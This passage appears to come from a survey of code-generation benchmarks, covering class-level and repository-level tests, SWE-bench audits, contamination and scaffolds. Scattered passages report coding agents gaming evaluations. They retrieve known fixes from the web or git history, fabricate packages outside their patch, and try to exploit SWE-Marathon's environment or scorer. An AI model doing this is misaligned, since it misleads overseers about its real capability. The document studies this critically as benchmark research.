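The holistic strategy was best for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With five attempts, GPT-4 solved 6 to 9 percentage points more classes this way than with the other strategies. The other models did better writing one method at a time. SantaCoder, CodeGeeX, InCoder and Instruct-CodeGen did better when the prompt included their earlier methods, while WizardCoder and Instruct-StarCoder did better without them. Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker models made poor use of long prompts. Mistakes in earlier methods can also mislead a model.

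Models were better at using fields than at calling other methods. On average, they wrote only about 28% of the methods that call one or two others correctly. In one failure, GPT-3.5 wrote a health calculator whose constructor stored the "male" and "female" entries separately, but the code then looked for the "female" entry in the dictionary that held only the "male" one.

### Newer results on longer classes

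All of those models are now obsolete, and later work has mostly kept the holistic strategy. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* adopted it because newer models handle long prompts better. ClassEval-Pro tested this more directly with 300 longer tasks, which average about nine methods and 118 lines. It added two strategies that first work out which methods depend on which. Bottom-up generation starts with the methods that others rely on, and top-down generation starts with the methods that rely on others. The table shows the percentage of classes that each model got right on one attempt:

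| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 37.9 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 31.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 38.3 | 7.5 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 37.3 | 34.7 |

For four of the five models, holistic generation was the best strategy or within four points of it. Writing methods separately was the worst for all five. The paper's abstract reports that structured strategies such as bottom-up help weaker models by up to 9.4 points, a gain that only GPT-5.1 showed. Bottom-up generation made Qwen3-30B slightly worse and Kimi-K2 much worse. GPT-5.1 surprisingly scored below the far smaller Qwen3-30B, possibly in part because of a problem with output format or length. Stronger models have since replaced all five, so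 48.4% probably understates what the best current models can do.

With the holistic strategy, Qwen3-480B got 84.2% of methods right but only 45.6% of classes. Chen and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models struggle to coordinate methods. The gap alone doesn't show that, because if each method independently had an 84.2% chance of being right, all the methods in a nine-method class would be right only 21% of the time.

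In their analysis of 500 partly correct classes, the main cause of failure was faulty logic in 56.2% of cases and a broken dependency in 38.0%. In one class with a broken dependency, the constructor stored a value as `_session_id` and a method later tried to read `session_id`. In another, the model added a required `table` argument to a method that should have read the table from a field, which broke the code that called it.

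ClassEval-Pro's tasks are long but not very natural. Each combines classes from recent GitHub projects, for example a database query builder and a game player's inventory. Language models wrote the tests and the reference solutions. Each solution had to pass its tests, and the tests had to run at least 90% of its lines. However, the model that wrote the solution could see the tests, so a mistaken expectation in them could still end up in the solution.

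### Classes taken from real projects

In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) compared ClassEval with RealClassEval, their collection of 400 classes from real Python projects. Half of its classes come from an older dataset that the models had probably trained on, and half from projects created after March 2025. Seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, passed 84% to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but only 25% to 34% on RealClassEval. Scores on the older and newer classes were almost the same, so memorisation seems to have made little difference.

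These percentages are the share of tests passed, not of classes that pass every test, so they can't be compared with GPT-4's 37.0% in the original ClassEval study.

On ClassEval, 72% of errors were assertion errors, meaning the code ran but gave a wrong result. On the real classes, 46% to 49% were attribute errors, where code uses a field or method that the object doesn't have. Another 22% to 24% were type errors, such as passing a method the wrong kind of value. No failure came from invalid Python syntax.

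Rahman and colleagues conclude that models struggle to implement real classes, but their prompt contained only the class skeleton. In one of their examples, a method should return "the domain that will be used to identify the subdomain", and the original code does this by calling `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. `get_domain` does not appear in the skeleton, so even an expert programmer would have to guess.

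The tests may also have failed correct code. Pynguin generated them automatically from the original classes, and such a tool can test for behavior that the description doesn't require. Some tests checked details of an object's type. The tests could miss errors too, because they covered only 58.7% of branches in the real classes, compared with 93.2% in ClassEval.

The researchers tested some of these explanations. The gap remained among classes with few links to other code, and adjusting for test coverage reduced it only slightly. They acknowledge they couldn't separate the difficulty of writing a class from the effect of missing project context.

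Two other results suggest that the missing context matters a lot. Removing every docstring left the outcome unchanged in 87% of comparisons. If the models had mainly failed to follow the docstrings, removing them should have made more difference. Rahman and colleagues report that models also started at 24% to 34% on RepoClassBench, another set of real classes, but gained 40 to 54 points with tools for searching and analysing the project. The low scores on RealClassEval are therefore weak evidence about a coding agent that can read the whole project.

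### Functions inside repositories

Several benchmarks remove a function from a real project, have the model write a replacement, and run tests with the replacement in place. *EvoCodeBench* (2024) supplies a signature, a written requirement and the repository. It also records the reference dependencies, the parts of the project that the original function uses. The first version had 275 functions from 25 repositories. Its designers planned to release new versions regularly so that models would not have seen the tasks in training.

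DevEval's requirements took more work to write. Comments in real code are often vague, so thirteen developers spent about 674 person-hours writing new requirements, *DevEval* (2024) reports. The benchmark's designers also tried to match the mix of dependencies in 500 real projects. In an earlier version, *DevEval* (January 2024), 28% of the dependencies were in other files, close to the 30% in the real projects and above the 19% in CoderEval. The published version by Li, Li and colleagues (2024) has 1,825 functions, and GPT-4 had the best pass@1 at 53.0%.

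Tests that need a whole project are hard to keep working. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) tests a new search method on CoderEval and DevEval. In that study's environment, 209 of DevEval's reference solutions failed their own tests. The study counted those tasks as failures for every method, so the highest possible DevEval score was 88.5%. This maximum may differ in other environments.

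Liang and colleagues' REPOCOD benchmark has 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. The reference solutions average 332 tokens, about three times as many as CoderEval's. To find the relevant tests, the researchers replaced each function with code that always fails, ran the project's whole test suite and kept the tests that no longer passed. They kept an average of about 313 tests per function, including tests of other code that calls the function.

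None of the ten models that Liang and colleagues tested solved more than 30% of REPOCOD, and the best result on the 257 functions that depend on other files was 25%. But 208 of those functions come from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, so that result may reflect scikit-learn more than repositories in general. REPOCOD also includes only functions with more than ten lines of docstring, which leaves out the many that have only a short description.

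In a similar benchmark, *RepoST* (2025), GPT-4o scored highest, at 39.5%. More detailed docstrings raised scores considerably, which suggests that some failures came from unclear requirements. The DevEval, REPOCOD and RepoST scores all come from older models and probably understate what current models can do.

### How the choice of context affects scores

Many repositories are too large to fit into a prompt, so the benchmark or the tool under test has to select part of the code. Liang and colleagues compared three ways to select code on REPOCOD. The first used the whole file around the missing function. The other two retrieved functions from across the repository, one by shared words and the other by similarity of meaning.

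The commercial models did best with the current file. This makes sense for REPOCOD, because 723 of its 980 reference solutions call no project code outside that file. Retrieval may also miss a useful helper that doesn't resemble the function calling it. For example, a search for code about late fees could easily miss a general function for rounding money. Retrieval helped greatly on CrossCodeEval, where every line depends on another file. Which context looks best therefore depends partly on how the designers chose the tasks.

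Similar code from elsewhere helps less than code from the project itself. Rahman and colleagues gave models two similar classes from their older dataset. This raised the average pass rate by 4.3 points when the skeleton had only some of its docstrings and by 1.6 points when it had all of them. The examples reduced most kinds of error but sometimes led models to import libraries that weren't available.

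*RepoScope* (2025), a method for selecting context, adds functions that call the missing one. These callers can show which arguments the function receives and how its result is used. *ReCUBE* (2026) avoids most of the selection problem by using a small group of files that people have already identified as working together. It removes the function bodies and import statements from one file and gives the model the rest of the group. The model still has to find the useful parts of those files.

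A benchmark can also give the model the reference dependencies. For the late fee, the prompt would include `days_late` and `DAILY_FEE` but leave out the rest of the project. The model then doesn't have to search for the dependencies, but the list reveals part of the solution because it comes from the code the model is supposed to write. Here it shows that the original programmer called a function to count the days, which the model might otherwise have done in its own code. Yu and colleagues note that users usually don't know these dependencies in advance.

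Supplying the dependencies to the model is still useful as an experiment. If the model succeeds with them but fails with ordinary retrieval, its main problem is probably finding the right code. If it fails both times, better search is unlikely to be enough. CoderEval, EvoCodeBench and DevEval all record the information needed for this comparison.

Yang and colleagues' comparison on PolyCodeEval includes coding agents, which choose their own context. An agent's score therefore measures both how well it finds context and how well it writes code.

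### Decisions the benchmark has already made

Most benchmarks of this kind give the model a function's signature and sometimes its docstring, as *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) points out. The model therefore doesn't have to decide whether the function should exist, where it belongs, or what it should take and return. In the library program, a developer would first have to decide whether to calculate the late fee in a method of `Loan`, in a billing module or by extending an existing function. ClassEval's skeletons also specify such details for every method in a class.

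The model also can't change the code that calls its function. Suppose the receipt should show the number of late days next to the fee. The best solution might be to return both values and update every caller, but this would fail on a benchmark that replaces only one function. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) argues that benchmarks should judge a function by what its callers need. REPOCOD partly does this, because some of its tests reach the function through other code, but the callers stay fixed.

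When a programmer writes a function for a new feature, the code that calls it might not exist yet. Prompts that include those callers give the model information from a finished project that the original programmer may not have had. *HumanEvo* (2024) tries to make evaluation more realistic by accounting for how a repository changes over time.

These benchmarks rarely test design across several files. ClassEval excludes networking, graphical interfaces and other tasks that often involve several classes, and its methods take only simple values such as numbers and text as arguments. Even benchmarks built from real repositories usually score one function at a time by running its tests. A model can pass every test if it duplicates the project's `days_late` function inside `late_fee` instead of calling it, but the maintainers would then have to keep both versions consistent.

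## Changing or building whole repositories, scored by tests

SWE-bench gives the model only an issue and the repository as it stood just before somebody fixed that issue. The model must decide which functions to change or add and where, whereas the prompt in a function-level benchmark names the function and its place in the project. The model's patch may edit any file and add or delete functions.

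### From an issue to a verdict

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its fix. They dropped the pull request if the project wouldn't install or if no test went from failing to passing.

The two runs also determine which tests count. For the library's late fee, the result might be:

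| Test | Old code | With the human fix | Role in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book four days late costs 100 cents | Fails | Passes | Must change from fail to pass |
| The receipt shows the book's title | Passes | Passes | Must keep passing |
| The yearly report adds up | Fails | Fails | None |

After the model submits its patch, the scorer applies it to the old code, adds the pull request's test files, which the model never sees, and runs them. The model solves the task only if every test in the first two groups passes. The first group checks that the patch fixes the issue, and the second checks that it hasn't broken anything else. A patch that printed the fee instead of the book's title would pass the first test in the table and fail the second.

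The median task has 51 tests that must keep passing, but 60% of tasks have only one test of the fix itself, which must change from fail to pass.

In the first tests, in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It saw only the files that a search program put into the prompt, chosen because they shared words with the issue. In almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed editing when it had room for 27,000 tokens. Even with exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%. Later scores come mostly from coding agents, which can search the repository themselves.

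### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Some issues were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes or failed for reasons unrelated to the patch. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers checking each task independently (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). There were 93 developers, according to *UTBoost* (2025), a study that added tests to SWE-bench. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, which companies used for the next year and a half to compare coding agents.

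The selection favoured small, clear tasks. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and 87% are bug fixes.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the prompt didn't describe. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous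 faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too strict. The task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user asks for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix includes a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the import fails and the tests don't run.

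The tests for the task sympy-18199 check behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the root zero when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return zero as a root, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. A small check would fix this, but the original pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the prompt contains only the one about zero, so a model that fixes exactly what the prompt describes can still fail.

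The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of Verified. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% after checking 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model can't score much above 84% unless it guesses the missing details or has memorized them.

### Models that recite the fix

Some models seemed to remember those details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is correct.

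OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every Verified task, for 15 turns each, to see what details of the fix they could produce. All three reproduced fixes or exact details of the issue text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced Django's new rule for valid usernames and the number of the changed line.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer to another task as the exact human fix, but the two differ. The human fix makes Django's login function stop early if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 gave the right condition but put it before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so some valid logins would fail. The model had very probably seen the fix, but the version it recalled might not have passed the tests.

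GPT-5 could see the human fix during the questioning and could have revealed parts of it. Another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment is good evidence that contamination affects models from several companies, but it doesn't measure how much contamination raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

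Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder benchmark with less contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Of these, 731 are public, 858 stay hidden for later checks, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The open-source projects all have licences, such as the GPL, that the designers expected to discourage companies from training on the code. The human fixes average 107 lines across 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in SWE-bench.

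Prompts in SWE-Bench Pro also include a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. These additions should prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But the requirements also describe behaviour that a model would otherwise have to work out, so some of the extra failures may have been real mistakes.

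OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) dates to July 2026. The leading score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

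Larger budgets may explain part of the rise in scores. The starting figure of 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort and a limit of $2 per task. With high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results, where no cost limit is given.

The broken tasks had four main faults: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, tests that checked too little, and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in a task from the OpenLibrary project, the prompt specified one space but the hidden test required two, so code that followed the prompt failed.

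An earlier audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had found similar problems. The post appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and covered 100 random tasks, reviewed with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests checked too little. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task has an incorrect test, because the original programmers wrote an "is not one of" operator that did the opposite of what its name means. The test expects "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a correct operator fails.

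Models could score above 70% even with 30% of the tasks flawed, because tests that check too little make a task easier, and a model may guess or remember a detail that the prompt leaves out. Agents could also look up the answer. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from later changes stored in the repository's history. With both sources closed, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Choosing code that models haven't trained on doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, because it happens during the test.

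In October 2026 Scale AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. More than half of the changes affected only the files that run and read the tests. Engineers could add a requirement that was missing from a prompt, but they did not weaken a test to fit the prompt. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

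In one repaired task, a program lists the applications on a Mac and should use an application's folder name if its name is unreadable. The agents returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Once the prompt specified removing `.app`, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on this task solved it. The best score on the repaired benchmark is 99.4%, by Claude Opus 5. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the benchmark. The new prompts also leave fewer decisions to the model, which makes them less like ordinary requests.

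### Wrong patches that pass the tests

The two OpenAI audits looked mainly for correct solutions that fail the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' patches that had passed Verified's tests, looking for incorrect ones. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of a project's test files, 7.8% of these patches failed.

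Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests designed to give different results on an agent's patch and the human fix. The results differed for 29.6% of the patches. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and concluded that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. From both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, and that counting them as correct raises the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

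One of their examples again comes from SymPy, which is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation turned off, it rejected ordinary points too. An agent's patch skipped the check in that case, which removed the reported error but also let imaginary coordinates through. The original tests accepted both this patch and the human fix, which corrected the check itself.

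*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, strengthened the tests in two steps. A language model first wrote tests for code near the human fix that the existing tests didn't reach. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the fix that passed every test so far, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

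Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests enforcing details of the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the final results. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, about 15% of the total.

Even one of the study's main examples is debatable. A Django issue calls for passing the database password to another program through an environment variable. The human fix first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches that don't convert it pass the original test but fail a new one that uses a non-text password. Such a password would cause a real error, but the issue, as the study summarises it, doesn't mention this. By OpenAI's standard, the new test could count as checking unstated behaviour. If many other new tests are like it, fewer than 19.8% of the patches are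 wrong in a way their users would recognise.

### Why a pull request's tests are a poor specification

Programmers write tests for a pull request to show that their own change works, so they can safely import a new function by the name they gave it. They have no reason to allow for someone else's solution. OpenAI adds that issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions between contributors and maintainers, so the issue text, the merged code and the tests may correspond to slightly different changes.

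Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is only known to distinguish those two versions. It may check a single example of the intended behaviour, or depend on the exact wording of an error message. The same test can therefore accept a bad patch and reject a good one. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many valid patches a set of tests accepts as well as how many faults it finds.

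Longer prompts don't fully solve this problem, because telling the model what a strict test expects can reveal part of the solution. Dan and colleagues found prompts that described the human fix file by file. Tests are also a poor measure of a patch's quality. The research organisation METR found that maintainers often wouldn't accept patches from high-scoring models, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*.

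### Whether flawed tasks can still rank models

A benchmark with flawed tasks may still put models in the right order. If a task is impossible, every model fails it, which lowers all the scores by the same proportion. If 30% of tasks are impossible and two models solve 80% and 60% of the others, they score 56% and 42%, so the gap shrinks but the better model stays ahead. The order changes only if the flaws affect the models differently. For example, if the weaker model has memorised the solutions to half of the impossible tasks, it gains 15 points and moves ahead with 57%.

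The results of *SWE-ABS* allow a rough check. Yu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 agents before and after strengthening the tests, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of agents and d is the number of places an agent moved. A value of 1 means the order didn't change. The study found a correlation of 0.82, which with 30 agents corresponds to a typical shift of about five places. The agent in first place dropped to fifth. The top five had started within 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, of one another, so this result doesn't show much about whether Verified can separate a strong agent from a much weaker one. It probably can, but a difference of two or three points is poor evidence that one agent is better.

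Lookups are a more serious problem because some models use them much more than others. Jain found generally smaller effects for GPT models than for recent Claude models. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its coding index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. After the change, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The new tasks also differ in other ways, so copying may not fully explain the new ranking.

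### New tasks and private code

Epoch AI reports that the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five languages and never submitted the solutions to those projects. There is therefore no published fix for a model to memorise or look up. For each task, a person wrote a program to check the solution, instead of reusing tests from old pull requests. These programs check what the software does, not how the code is organised. The prompts are shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

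Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a competitor to its own DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while both rates were near zero for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, but the 24% figure is in line with the other audits.

Terminal-Bench, from the Laude Institute, has agents work on a command line. Its tasks go beyond code changes, but like SWE-bench, it runs each task in an isolated environment and scores it with tests. Version 4.1 has 66 tasks and makes up a third of the coding index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. The other two parts are FrontierCode, which is meant to measure whether maintainers would merge a change, and a set of technical questions about code. DeepSWE was no longer part of the index by late 2026.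 An attempt that passes by cheating scores zero.

Benchmarks can also keep solutions away from models by using private company code. Real-SWE, described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), has ten tasks from codebases that companies licensed to its makers. (It is unrelated to *RealSWE*, the study of casual requests to coding agents.) In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax, and the agent has to add it. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside service, and others collect no tax. Some customers are also exempt. If the tax service rejects an address, the code must report it without delaying the invoice. It must also file each sale once the customer has paid. The prompt describes these rules but names no files or functions.

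Six of the eight models on Real-SWE also have scores on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Its Hard set consists of 51 tasks that several models had failed. The table shows the percentage of tasks or attempts that each model solved:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | V2 Hard set | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 | 18.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
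| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 84.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 82.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 | 31.2 |

These results date from September and October 2026. The models may have seen the public projects and fixes behind SWE-Bench Pro in training, and its prompts now state nearly everything the tests require. Real-SWE removes both advantages, and its tasks also involve several connected services. We can't tell from the table how much each difference affects the scores.

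The order of the models on Real-SWE is much less certain than the overall drop. Each model made eight attempts at each of the ten tasks. Solving one more task on all eight attempts would add ten points, enough to move GLM-5.3 from fourth place to a tie for first. Several models also ran with different agents and settings on the two benchmarks.

Specific Labs says that everything its tests require is either in the prompt or reasonably easy to discover. SWE-Bench Pro made a similar effort, and outsiders found the remaining faults because they could inspect its public tasks. Keeping the code private protects against contamination but makes such an audit much harder.

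### How the agent's tools affect the score

A repository score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Older models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report. Some models often failed because they couldn't use the tools correctly.

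For newer models, the effect can be much smaller. Dan and colleagues ran three models on all 642 repaired tasks with three scaffolds. One, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
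| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models' scores. But both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement, so this result may not hold on harder tasks. Token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. Runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success, though this may be partly because agents are more likely to reach that step on easier tasks.

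The scaffold and the scorer also have to prevent cheating. When Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one outside their patch. Their code then passed the tests in their own workspace but failed when the scorer applied only the patch to a clean copy of the project.

Small differences in instructions can affect scores. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI explains that it instructs models not to change the tests. Otherwise, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, and this sensible change would then fail the original tests. Epoch AI also reports that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Comparing scores from before and after the upgrade therefore can't show by itself how much a model improved.

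### Building whole programs

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ProgramBench as a test of how well agents turn an idea in a prompt into a new program. An agent building from scratch has to make design decisions that an existing repository would already have settled, and it has no existing code to copy conventions from or to break.

Tests can score a whole program without relying on its function names or other internal details. For example, one task in FrontierSWE is to rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. A scorer can run the same commands in both versions and compare the results. This method requires a thorough description of the expected behaviour. The original git provides this, but a new library system would have no existing version to compare against.

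Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. They include research projects such as training a weather-forecasting model, so a high score would reflect more than coding ability. Each attempt gets a score from 0% to 100%, so an unfinished program can earn partial credit.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 long tasks in software engineering and related fields. Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, about ten times what Kimi K3 used per solved task in the higher-usage case above. In June 2026, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent tried to exploit the environment or the scorer, even though the designers had tested both for loopholes. Each task is worth five percentage points, so a single loophole or unfair test can change a score more than most model improvements would.

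## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the task

Two benchmarks usually differ in their tasks as well as their prompts. Some researchers have therefore written several prompts for the same task and scored all the answers with the same tests, so that only the prompt can explain a consistent difference in scores.

Published benchmarks use eight main kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What it contains | What it leaves to the model | Example |
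|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with docstring | A function's name, inputs and purpose, often with examples | How to compute the result | HumanEval |
| Plain instruction | The task in a few sentences | The structure of the code | BigCodeBench, short version |
| Contest statement | A puzzle with exact input and output formats | The algorithm | APPS |
| Description with tests | A sentence and a few tests | Details that only the tests show | MBPP |
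| Issue text | A report of a bug or a wish | Where and how to change the code | SWE-bench |
| Detailed specification | Required behaviour, often with the names the tests use | The implementation | SWE-Bench Pro |
| Short informal request | The problem and little else | Much of the intended behaviour | RealSWE |
| Conversation | An opening request, then answers or corrections | What to ask, and how to fit in later requirements | SWE-INTERACT |

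### Docstrings and short instructions

BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that require calls to software libraries, and each task comes with two prompts. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the longer one as a detailed docstring with a description, parameter types, usage examples and notes, and the shorter one as a condensed version that reads like a request a person might type. Both versions use the same tests, which average 5.6 per task and cover about 99% of the code's branches. Models differ more on a subset of 148 hard tasks than on the rest.

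Models scored an average of 8.5% lower with the short version in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026). That is a fairly small loss for a prompt without worked examples. In the late-fee task, an example showing that four days cost 100 cents would confirm both the rate and the unit. The short version omits the examples and also replaces the code comment with an instruction, so the comparison can't show which change caused the drop.

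### Correcting flawed prompts

Siddiq and colleagues examined 3,566 prompts from nine benchmarks and found at least one flaw in 82% of them. Many of the flaws are cosmetic. The most common, a badly formatted documentation comment, appeared in 1,835 prompts. The function name didn't match the function's purpose in 1,321 prompts, but 1,249 of these came from two collections that give every function a generic name such as `problem`. Only 124 prompts (3.5%) had an unclear description.

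Some of the supposed flaws are also debatable. One HumanEval example shows a blank line as the result of a call that returns `None`, and the study counts this as an error. But an interactive Python session displays nothing for `None`, so the example is arguably correct.

The researchers then corrected HumanEval's prompts in Python and in a Java translation, and tested five models on them. They concluded that the corrections can improve results in Python but bring no significant improvement in Java. Their figures for pass@1 with all corrections applied give this conclusion little support:

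| Model | Python, original | Python, corrected | Java, original | Java, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.9% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% |
| StarCoder | 3.5% | 2.5% | 75.5% | 57.4% |
| SantaCoder | 0.2% | 0.5% | 69.0% | 53.2% |
| WizardCoder | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.3% | 53.4% |
| CodeGen-2.5 | 6.6% | 3.9% | 21.9% | 15.0% |

In Python, only GPT-3.5 gained more than a fraction of a point. WizardCoder's Python figures are probably a copying error, because they are identical to SantaCoder's and contradict another row of the same table, which gives WizardCoder 8.5% on the same original prompts. In Java, all five models did much worse after the corrections.

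The corrections probably left the prompts inconsistent with their tests. One correction gave functions more suitable names, and every model then scored zero on those tasks in both languages. GPT-3.5 had scored 87.5% on the six Java tasks in this group. Most likely, the tests still called the functions by their old names. The Python scores are also implausibly low, since ChatGPT solved 73.2% of the original HumanEval in the study by Liu and colleagues. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether tidier prompts help.

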